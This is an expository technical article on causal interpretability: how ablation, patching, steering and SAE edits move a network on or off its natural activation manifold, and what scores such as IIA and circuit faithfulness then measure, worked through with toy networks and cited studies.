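# On-manifold and off-manifold interventions in causal interpretability, and what an explanation score means under each

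## Background: edits, realistic states and explanation scores

Researchers in causal interpretability test explanations of a trained neural network by changing something inside it, letting the rest compute as usual, and recording the effect on the output. The explanation might be that a certain group of units encodes the name of a city, or that the network solves a task by a certain algorithm. The change is called an intervention, or edit. On-manifold edits leave the network in an internal state much like those that ordinary inputs produce, while off-manifold edits put it in a state unlike any of those. Papers tend to report the numbers from both kinds of edit in the same words, although researchers disagree about whether the two kinds support the same conclusions.

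### A network as a set of known equations

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token and its position into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these vectors, and a last step converts the final vector at each position into probabilities for the next token. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation, as is any single number within it, which is the output of one unit. A forward pass is one complete calculation from input to output. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to the vector it received, and this running sum is the residual stream. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied two Llama models, and the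 residual stream in the smaller one holds 2,048 numbers at every position.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write a network's computation as a recursion. The input is a⁽⁰⁾ = x, each layer computes a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), and the last vector is the output. Anyone who has the network's weights, the numbers that training fixed, can write down every f in full. This is why Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat a network as a causal model: a set of variables, each with a mechanism that gives its value from the values of the others. They point out that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about such a system. We still lack a description that a person can follow. Researchers can also read and set any unit in a network exactly, which they can't do with the weather or an economy. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and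 Ambiguous Effects*, likewise calls neural networks complete causal graphs, since they fully explain how any valid input becomes an output.

One of the examples that Geiger and colleagues give is small enough to work by hand. The network takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns the larger. Three hidden units compute

Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), Y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

where ReLU leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. The output is Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃). For the inputs 3 and 1 the hidden units take the values 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 3.

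### Observing a value and setting it

A falling barometer lets people predict bad weather because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) uses this example to distinguish predictions based on observing a variable's value from predictions based on setting the variable to that same value. Judea Pearl introduced the notation Set(X = x) for the second case in 1993; it later became do(X = x). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an intervention on X "overrides the normal equation for X" and leaves the other equations unchanged. The imposed value therefore carries no information about the usual causes of X, and it affects only variables that depend on X.

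In the small network, an observer who sees Y₂ = 0 on an unedited run can infer that the first input was at least as large as the second, but setting Y₂ to 0 does not change the inputs. Suppose the inputs stay at 3 and 1 and a researcher sets Y₂ to 2. The hidden state is now (2, 2, 4), and the equation for Z, which the edit did not change, gives 4. No pair of inputs produces that hidden state, because Y₁ and Y₂ are never both positive without an edit.

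Joshi and colleagues illustrate the distinction with refusals in a language model. If a layer's activations h differ between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, then refusal is readable from that layer, and p(y | h) differs from p(y). Whether the layer influences refusal depends on p(y | do(h := h̃)), the probability of behaviour y after somebody replaces h with a chosen value h̃. If such replacements change refusal, then intervening at this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions, but Joshi and colleagues add that this does not yet show that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism.

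Ablation is one of three families of edit that recur in the literature. It removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation with a substitute value such as zero, and the researcher then checks how the model's behavior changes.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, and then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing some of the new activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, the copied activations were related to the landmark. They probably had little to do with the prompt being in English, since both prompts are in English.

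Steering adds a vector to the activations, commonly at every token position, to push behaviour in some direction. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the vector is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. The paper also cites earlier work in which a single direction in the residual stream was enough to switch refusal on or off.

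Steering, ablation and patching all fit the form H ↦ H + Δ(H), which *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses for an intervention. Here H is the activation and Δ(H) is the edit. The edit is the same vector for every input in ordinary steering, but in ablation and patching it depends on the activation it replaces.

### Three meanings of "on-manifold"

In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth curve, a smooth surface, or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Interpretability researchers use the word loosely. The network that finds the larger of two numbers has three hidden units but only two inputs, so the hidden states its inputs can produce form a folded sheet in three-dimensional space. The point (2, 2, 4) lies off that sheet. Nobody can draw the corresponding sheet for a language model, and researchers who call a state on-manifold may be using any of three tests.

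The strictest is exact reachability: some input produces precisely this state, with no edit. Mishra and colleagues work with this test. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are only countably many prompts, and only finitely many once the model has a maximum input length. The activations with a prompt behind them are then scattered points in a continuous space, and the authors call everything else a hole. (The word "reachable" needs some care. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, use "reachable set" for the states that an experiment visits with its edits included, so a state can belong to their set although no input produces it.)

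A less strict test is whether the state lies in the region where activations from realistic inputs are dense. Most people mean this region when they say "activation manifold" without qualification. Luo and colleagues estimated it by training a diffusion model, a type of generative model best known for producing images, on one billion residual-stream activations. The model generates new activations from noise, and in their statistical comparisons these are almost indistinguishable from real ones. Such samples pass the density test but almost certainly fail exact reachability, because a sampler that draws from a continuous range would hit one of the scattered reachable points only by chance. Conversely, the activations from a prompt of random characters are exactly reachable but can lie far from any that ordinary text produces. Luo and colleagues also show a strongly steered Llama model repeating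 one phrase over and over, and they attribute this kind of damage to activations pushed off the manifold.

Both tests ignore what the edit was for. A researcher who edits an activation usually wants it to stand for something in particular, say an input of class A in place of class B. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, therefore compare the edited state with the natural states of the intended class alone, and call it divergent if it falls outside the set of states that inputs of that class produce. Their toy network makes the difference plain. Four numbers h₁ to h₄ feed three units,

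u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and the network answers "class A" if the sum s = u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive. Class-A inputs produce only the states [1, 0, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 1, 0], for which s is 0.25 and 0.5. Class-B inputs produce only [0, 0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1, 1], and for both of these s is 0.

Suppose that an edit meant to produce a class-A state produces [0, 0, 1, 0]. This state passes the first two tests, because an input produces it exactly and it is one of only four states that the network ever has. But it is the wrong state for class A, and a check that compared it with the pooled activations of both classes would miss the error.

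Whether the state [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] counts as on-manifold depends on the test. It is the average of the two class-A states, and no input produces it, so it fails exact reachability and is divergent under Grant and colleagues' strict definition. But it lies in the middle of a looser region they also use, the convex hull of the class, which contains every weighted average of the class's natural states. With the weights above, u₁, u₂ and u₃ are all 0, so their sum is 0, which is the output for class B. A state at the geometric centre of class A therefore need not behave as class-A states do, and describing an edit as on-manifold tells readers little unless the paper names the test.

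### Explanation scores

An explanation score measures how well an explanation predicts the results of edits, or how large a component's effect is. In an example of the second kind from Kadu and colleagues, patching one attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) raises the logit difference by 0.5. A logit is the raw number the model assigns to a candidate next token before converting these numbers into probabilities, and the logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a rival. Published scores usually average such effects over many prompts and edits. Some authors also rescale them. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) divides the average effect of an edit by that of a reference patch, so that 0 means no improvement and 1 means the same average gain as the reference. Two edits can both score 1 and leave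 the network in quite different states because, as that paper points out, the score compares effects on behaviour and does not measure similarity between hidden vectors.

The best-known score of the first kind is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Geiger and colleagues explain it with a task in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this task checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The proposed explanation is that one group of four hidden units in the network holds the first result and another group of four holds the second. To test it, we can run the network on an input in which both pairs match, so the answer is True, and replace the second group's values with those from a run in which the second pair did not match. If the explanation is right, the network's answer should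 change to False. IIA is the share of such replacements after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

In the hand-built network that Geiger and colleagues use for this task, each group of first-layer units depends only on its own pair of shapes. Copying one group from one run into another therefore gives exactly the hidden layer that a mixed input would have produced, with the first pair from one run and the second pair from the other. Because an ordinary input can produce the edited state, IIA describes how the network treats ordinary inputs. In a trained network, the copied part and the part left in place may take values that never occur together, so the edit may create a hidden layer that no input produces.

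Some scores with similar names involve no edit. In automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of what a feature responds to, and another model predicts the feature's activations from that description. A common score, called the simulation score, is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes it among its four metrics. This score relies only on observation, so a high value means that the description predicts when the feature is active, but doesn't show whether the feature has any effect.

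For scores that rest on edits, the hard part is choosing the estimand, which Joshi and colleagues define as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, observe that researchers treat patching results as evidence about the model's natural mechanism, i.e. how it produces its output on realistic inputs, and that this assumes the model could plausibly be in the edited state. The network that finds the larger of two numbers shows why this assumption matters. With the inputs at 3 and 1, setting Y₂ from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Swapping the inputs to 1 and 3 also takes Y₂ from 0 to 2, but Y₁ falls from 2 to 0 and the output stays at 3. Both results are correct, even though the same increase in Y₂ comes with a change in output of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. It is therefore unclear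 what a score describes when it is computed from an edit that creates a state the network never enters by itself.

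## How each kind of edit moves the network's state

Changing the input is the only edit that always leaves the network in a state that some input can produce. The network computes every activation from the new prompt, so the natural correlations between activations survive. But a new prompt changes thousands of activations at once, and researchers can't tell from the output alone which of them mattered. To isolate a component, they have to hold part of the state fixed while they change the rest, which can produce a state that no input would. The edits below are ordered from those that keep the most of a natural state to those that keep the least. This order is rough because how far an edit moves the state also depends on the network, the prompts and the size of the change.

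Copying the entire residual stream at one layer, at every token position, from a source run into a target run breaks no correlations either. The later layers read only the residual stream, so they repeat the source run exactly and the network gives the source prompt's answer. Researchers therefore tend to copy the vector at a single position. Each vector is still natural on its own, with its internal correlations intact, but correlations between positions break because the vectors come from different prompts. Suppose the vector at the last token of the landmark's name comes from the prompt about the Louvre and all the others come from the prompt about the Colosseum. A later attention head then reads about the Louvre at one position and about the Colosseum at the neighbouring positions.

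### Mixing coordinates from two runs

When a patch covers only a single head or neuron, everything else at that depth keeps its value from the target run. The copied value is one the component does take, but it no longer follows from the component's current input or varies with the values of its neighbours.

Grant and colleagues use a disc to show how copying a neuron's value from one state into another can take the network off the manifold. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around zero. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Copying the first neuron's value from (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), a combination that never occurs naturally, although each neuron does take the value r in other states. This point is √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge.

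Only a narrow class of shapes avoids this. Grant and colleagues call a set of states patch-closed if copying any choice of coordinates from one member to another always gives a member of the set. They prove that a set is patch-closed exactly when it is the Cartesian product of its coordinates' ranges, meaning that every value a coordinate takes occurs with every combination of the other coordinates' values. The harder half of the proof builds an arbitrary combination of target values t₁, t₂ and so on, each of which occurs in some natural state. It starts from a natural state whose first coordinate is t₁, copies in t₂ from a state that has it, then t₃, and continues to the last. If no copy leaves the set, the finished combination is also in the set, and since the targets were arbitrary, the set must contain every combination. Among convex sets (those that contain the whole straight line between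 any two of their points), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes are patch-closed. Balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes are not. Some non-convex sets are also patch-closed, such as the four corners of a square whose sides are parallel to the axes.

Activations of real networks are correlated, so they are unlikely to fill a box. But the theorem guarantees only that, for some pair of natural states, patching some choice of coordinates from one into the other produces a state outside the manifold. It doesn't estimate how many patches do this or how far outside they go. It also treats the manifold as a region with a sharp boundary, so a patch that creates a possible but very rare combination still counts as inside.

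Subspace patching changes the axes along which the mixing happens. A network may store a variable along a direction that matches no single neuron, and distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding such directions. It learns a rotation Q, rewrites the activation h as Qh, copies a chosen block of the new coordinates from the source run into the target run, and rotates back. If D is the matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, the edited state is

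ĥ = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Q h_target + D Q h_source].

Training adjusts Q, with the network's weights frozen, until the edited output matches what the hypothesis predicts. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs of inputs. The edit leaves the target state unchanged outside the chosen subspace, so it can be much smaller than a patch of the full vector. It still breaks the correlation between the subspace and the rest of the state, and the theorem about boxes applies in the rotated coordinates. Even natural states that form a box along the neurons' axes can fail to form one along the DAS axes, just as a square turned by 45 degrees becomes a diamond. The standard training objective also depends only on the output, so it doesn't penalize edits that leave the region of natural states.

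### Substitutes for an ablated component

An ablation replaces a component's output with another value, which the rest of the network then uses. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) lists four choices for this value.

| Ablation | Substitute | What becomes unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The component's output on another input from the data | The combination with the rest of the state |
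| Mean | The component's average output over many inputs | The combination, and often the value, since no input need produce the average |
| Noise | The component's output after the researcher adds random noise to the input | The combination, and the input itself, since the noisy vectors match no tokens |
| Zero | A vector of zeros | The combination, and usually the value, since zero may lie far from anything the component produces |

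*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a fifth choice, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that least damages the model's predictions. The paper also points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, so there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

McGrath and colleagues chose resample ablation as probably the most principled option. Every substitute is a set of activations that occurs naturally, so it is more likely to preserve peculiarities such as the few very large values that language models tend to have. They argue that zero is typically out of distribution for a network trained without randomly switching off whole layers. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) takes each neuron's substitute from a matched alternative input, on the grounds that this avoids the out-of-distribution problem. A closely matched input makes a strange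 combination less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the rest of the state still comes from the original input and the two parts may not fit together, as in the disc example.

Zero ablation and mean ablation differ in whether they remove a component's average output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a reference set of prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If later layers rely on the average as a constant offset, the damage from zero ablation includes the loss of that offset as well as the loss of the information in the deviation.

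In some models, the choice between zero and mean ablation makes little practical difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) knocked out the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that were most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between samples. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods across grammatical tasks in seven model families. The resulting drops in performance correlated at 0.988 or higher in five families, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. However, the paper used a single average taken over all units in all layers. This average was very near zero in the five families with close agreement, but not in GPT-2. When it is near zero, the two ablations insert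 almost the same value and have to agree. The high correlations are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, because the averages for individual units could still be large and cancel out.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put zero, mean and resample ablation on a common scale. They work with pairs of prompts, one containing a true statement and the other a false one that differs in a single fact. Say that a unit's activation is a on one prompt and a′ on its partner. With the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and the difference Δ = a′ − a, inserting a value v amounts to a dose of

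λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. The experimenter does not choose the dose in zero, mean or resample ablation. For a neuron whose activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, m is 2 and Δ is −2, so zero ablation is a dose of −2, which overshoots the value for the false statement. If the activations are 2.1 and 1.9, zero ablation is a dose of −20. Mean ablation usually gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose also becomes large for pairs with a small difference. In resample ablation, the dose depends on which input supplies the substitute.

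Ahmad and colleagues treat doses between −1 and +1 as on-manifold. Their test applies to one activation at a time, so it is less strict than Grant and colleagues' criterion. At a dose of −1, the unit has a natural value for the partner prompt, while the surrounding activations still belong to the original prompt.

### A network with two units

A very small network shows how much the substitute can matter. It is an invented example and comes from none of the papers. The input x is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance, both hidden units copy it, so that h₁ = h₂ = x, and the output is

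h₁ + 10·max(0, h₁ − h₂ − 1).

On natural inputs, h₁ − h₂ is 0, so the bracket contains max(0, −1) = 0, the output is x, and h₂ has no effect on it. The natural states form four points on the line h₁ = h₂, and ablating h₂ can move the state off that line.

With zero ablation, h₂ is 0 and the second term becomes 10·max(0, x − 1), which adds 10 when x = 2 and 20 when x = 3. With mean ablation, h₂ is 1.5 and the term becomes 10·max(0, x − 2.5), which adds 5 when x = 3 and nothing otherwise. With resample ablation, h₂ is 0, 1, 2 or 3 independently of x, which gives 16 equally likely combinations of h₁ and h₂. Three of them change the output: h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0 adds 10, h₁ = 3 with h₂ = 0 adds 20, and h₁ = 3 with h₂ = 1 adds 10.

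| Input x | Change with zero | Change with mean | Average change with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | (20 + 10)/4 = 7.5 |
| Average | 30/4 = 7.5 | 5/4 = 1.25 | 10/4 = 2.5 |

The unedited network's average output is 1.5, so zero ablation assigns an idle unit an effect five times as large as that average. All three figures correctly measure what happens after the edit.

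Inserting only natural values doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Mean ablation inserts 1.5, which h₂ never equals, and takes the network off the line for every input. Resampling inserts only values that h₂ takes and leaves the state on the line in 4 of the 16 combinations, yet its average effect is twice as large. The effect here depends on how far h₂ falls below h₁. Mean ablation never puts h₂ more than 1.5 below h₁, whereas resampling sometimes puts it 3 below. McGrath and colleagues also point out that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many insertions. In a network with a threshold, the two results can differ a lot. If the researcher drew h₂ only from values that occur alongside the current h₁, or patched both units together from the same source, the second term would stay at 0.

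### Adding a vector and rebuilding the state

Patching and ablation overwrite part of a state, while steering with a mean-difference vector shifts the whole state. Steering from class B to class A adds the same vector to every class-B state. This moves the mean of class B onto the mean of class A but does not change the shape of the class-B distribution, so the edited states match the class-A distribution only if the two distributions have the same shape.

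In the four-number toy network of Grant and colleagues from the previous section, the two classes vary in different numbers. The class-A states [1, 0, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 1, 0] differ in the first two, and the class-B states [0, 0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1, 1] differ in the last. The class averages are [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1, 0.5], so the vector from B to A is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5]. Adding it to the two class-B states gives [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] and [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5]. Their average is the centre of class A, as intended, but they still differ only in the last number, which is constant in class A. One of them also contains −0.5 where every natural state has 0 or 1. Both edited states break the class-A pattern in which exactly one of the first two numbers is 1.

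A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one corresponds to a recognisable concept. An SAE lets them edit the activation by changing the strengths of its features. An encoder E turns the activation h into a strength for every feature, a decoder D adds up the directions weighted by those strengths, and the result, D(E(h)), replaces h. Because the reconstruction is imperfect, this replacement moves the state even before anyone changes a feature. It removes whatever the active features fail to capture, along with its correlations with the rest of the state.

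Clamping sets one feature to a fixed strength and, like patching, leaves the others unchanged, even those that normally rise and fall with it. If the fixed strength is within the feature's usual range, only the combination of features is unnatural. Researchers often go well beyond that range to get a visible effect. Grant and colleagues cite experiments by Lindsey and colleagues that multiplied feature values by up to 15. An edit this large keeps less of the natural state than any other in the catalogue, because no realistic input produces the value itself.

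### Measured distances from natural states

Grant and colleagues tested three of these methods on language models. In an experiment on how Llama-3-8B-Instruct tracks which attribute belongs to which person or thing, they added mean-difference vectors and recorded the edited states for 100 contexts at four token positions in every layer. They passed 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model through a pretrained SAE. They also took 1,000 edited states from Boundless DAS applied to a Llama-based model. Boundless DAS is a variant of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace.

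Their main measure is the earth mover's distance. If two sets of points were piles of earth, this would be the smallest average distance the earth must be carried to turn one pile into the other. Two samples of natural states are never identical, so some distance is expected even without an edit. They therefore paired each edited vector with the natural vector it was supposed to approximate, computed the distance from these natural counterparts to the general natural sample, and subtracted this baseline from the edited vectors' distance. All three methods exceeded the baseline. Mean-difference vectors did so even though they change the model's answers with high accuracy and move every state along a single direction.

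The paper supports this with seven further measures. One fits a flat patch through the nearest natural states and measures how far the edited state lies from it. Another estimates how densely natural states fill the space around the edited state. Because so many measures show a difference, the result is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one of them. These figures can't be used to rank the three methods, because each method was tested on its own task, set of layers and sample size. The earth mover's distance also counts all directions in activation space, including any that have no effect on later layers, so a large distance may not mean a large effect on behaviour.

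### How later layers respond to an ablation

An edit to one component also changes later activations, and those changes can partly undo the edit's effect. McGrath and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with all other layers held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and the later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

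The later layers were compensating. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more after attention layer 18 was ablated. The later MLP layers, which consist of ordinary neurons and alternate with the attention layers, normally lower the leading answer's logit somewhat, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Together these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest, and the average compensation stayed below 100% at every layer past the thirteenth. McGrath and colleagues named the increased contribution of later attention layers the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation for such backups, although an earlier study of GPT-2 had suggested it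 as the cause.

These results came from ablating whole layers on one set of factual prompts. Each ablation used substitutes from 15 other prompts because single substitutes gave noisy results. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary training text. Compensation appeared across several model families and sizes, but it was partial and very uneven. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and exceed the original effect on another.

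Part of the compensation needs no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number S proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm. If an ablation changes S to S′ and changes the head's direct effect by ΔDE, and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE.

Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, which makes S/S′ larger than 1 and scales up everything that remains. If the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that LayerNorm contributes, on average, around 30% of a head's direct effect.

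The choice of substitute matters here too. Among the tokens where one head in the small model Pythia-160M contributed most, the ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, although the head had been increasing that logit. Rushing and Nanda conclude that many observed cases of self-repair might be uninteresting consequences of pushing the model off its usual distribution, since there may be no input that produces the ablated state.

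But LayerNorm doesn't account for the best-documented backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) revisits a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads, the name movers, normally write the right name into the output. Removing all three lowered the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight heads at their original outputs lowered the difference by a further 0.57. With the LayerNorm scale fixed at its original value, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

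Compensation can also occur without an ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the prompt in GPT-2 XL, and attributed 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair to a backup response in other heads and MLP layers. It then found compensation in another model after storing the weights of such heads at low precision, which overwrites no activations and leaves the heads active but less accurate. The researchers deliberately chose poor settings for that test, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a model that people use.

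Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant components that an ablation activates. Ahmad and colleagues think that nothing switches on. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. This looks like repair, although the later component follows the same rule throughout. To test whether compensation generally works this way, Ahmad and colleagues varied how strongly they intervened on one or two neurons that carry much of a model's true-or-false judgement, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. As the intervention gets stronger, the response of a backup that activates only after a failure should stay flat and then jump, while that of a component with a fixed rule should change in proportion.

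Of the 81 downstream units tested, 68 responded proportionally, and 52 of those worked against the ablated signal. Straight lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the responses at the two half doses fairly well. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation tested. This need not contradict the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, because giving a neuron its value from the partner prompt doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm.

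These responses appear while the edited neuron stays within its natural range, so extreme substitute values can't be the whole cause of self-repair. However, the evidence for a fixed rule covers only one kind of judgement at one token. On the GPT-2 task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule. The figures from Gong and colleagues fit a fixed rule in one respect, because their backup heads already contributed 0.57 before the ablation and so were not dormant as a group.

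## A score is an average over a chosen set of edits

Zero, mean and resample ablation gave the idle unit in the two-unit network average effects of 7.5, 1.25 and 2.5. These figures differ because each is an average over a different set of edits. Each is exact, so more data would not bring them closer together.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a general form that fits most published scores. A researcher draws an input X from a stated input distribution D and an edit I from a stated intervention distribution Π, runs the edited network, and records an outcome Y(X, I) between 0 and 1. The score is an estimate of

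θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I from Π,

where E stands for the average over all possible draws. The estimand θ therefore depends on the inputs, the edits and the measure of the outcome. Π covers everything about the edit that can vary from run to run, such as which components change, how many change at once, and where the substitute values come from. Asiaee draws the edit independently of the input. If every substitute has to come from a closely matched prompt, the researcher needs a separate rule Π(I | X) for each input.

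More runs reduce the sampling error in the estimate of θ but do not change θ itself, which depends on Π. The average of n independent runs lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 runs and 95% confidence, this margin is about 0.019, regardless of which edits were used.

Researchers can sample edits unevenly and still estimate the original θ if they weight the outcomes to correct for it. Suppose severe edits make up 10% of Π, but a researcher looking for failures uses them in half of all runs. Multiplying each severe outcome by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each mild one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 before averaging corrects for this. Without these weights, the researcher would be estimating the score for a Π in which half the edits are severe.

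The same arithmetic applies to on-manifold and off-manifold edits. If a share w of the edits in Π are off-manifold, then

θ = (1 − w)·θ_on + w·θ_off,

where θ_on and θ_off are the average outcomes for the two kinds of edit. Say that explanation A correctly predicts the result of 98% of on-manifold edits and 60% of off-manifold ones, and explanation B predicts 90% and 80%. With w = 0.2, A scores 0.904 and B scores 0.88. With w = 0.8, A scores 0.676 and B scores 0.82. The better explanation depends on w, and readers can't work out w or either of the separate averages from the one number that a paper usually prints.

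### Three familiar scores

For interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), an edit consists of a donor input and a choice of which parts to copy from it. Y is 1 if the hypothesis predicts the output correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so an IIA of 0.9 means the predictions are correct for 90% of the edits in Π.

Normalised patching recovery uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted prompt is similar but lacks the information that the behaviour needs. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt while copying the chosen activations from the clean run. If g is a measure of the behaviour, such as a logit difference, then

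recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted)/(g_clean − g_corrupted).

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, recovery is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75, meaning the copied activations closed three quarters of the gap between the two runs.

The result of this formula can fall outside the range 0 to 1. A patched logit difference of 4 would give 1.25, and one of −2 would give −0.25. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the denominator can also be close to zero, which makes the ratio enormous. Asiaee clips each result, so that anything above 1 counts as 1 and anything below 0 counts as 0. This changes Y, and therefore the estimand. Two prompts with recoveries of 1.6 and 0.4 average 1.0 without clipping and 0.7 with it. Asiaee's justification is that extreme values can come from out-of-distribution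 edits rather than meaningful causal effects. But if so, a clipped average also hides how often such edits occurred.

Circuit faithfulness starts from a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components or connections that supposedly does most of the work on some task. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and calculates

faithfulness = E[g_circuit]/E[g_full],

where g_circuit comes from the ablated network and g_full from the intact one. The denominator involves no edit, so this is an average of the general form multiplied by a constant, although the outcome is unbounded. It estimates how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit still receives and transmits its usual signals.

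Barez and colleagues use the same ratio as their sufficiency score. Their necessity score is 1 − E[g_ablated]/E[g_full], where g_ablated comes from the network with only the circuit ablated. If either of two heads can produce the answer without the other, each head alone has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0. Barez and colleagues specify the substitute values in both formulas only as "some reference values", so two teams can apply the same formula to the same circuit and estimate different quantities.

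### Mild and severe swaps in one network

Asiaee tested how much a score changes when only Π changes. The test used a network with two hidden layers of 512 units each, which classified MNIST handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy. Asiaee made smaller versions by shrinking the second hidden layer. Variance-based pruning removed the units whose activations varied least, affine merging combined units through learned linear maps with an added constant, and random pruning served as a baseline. Each smaller network is a candidate explanation of the original, and a good one should respond to edits as the original does.

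Each trial used two images. Each retained unit had a fixed probability of being swapped, which meant replacing its value on one image with its value on the other. The test made the corresponding swaps in the original network. The score is the share of trials in which the two networks then predicted the same digit. With 256 units retained, the results were as follows.

| Smaller network | Score with 10% swapped | Score with 50% swapped |
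|---|---|---|
| Variance-based pruning | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Affine merging | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Random pruning | 0.954 | 0.521 |

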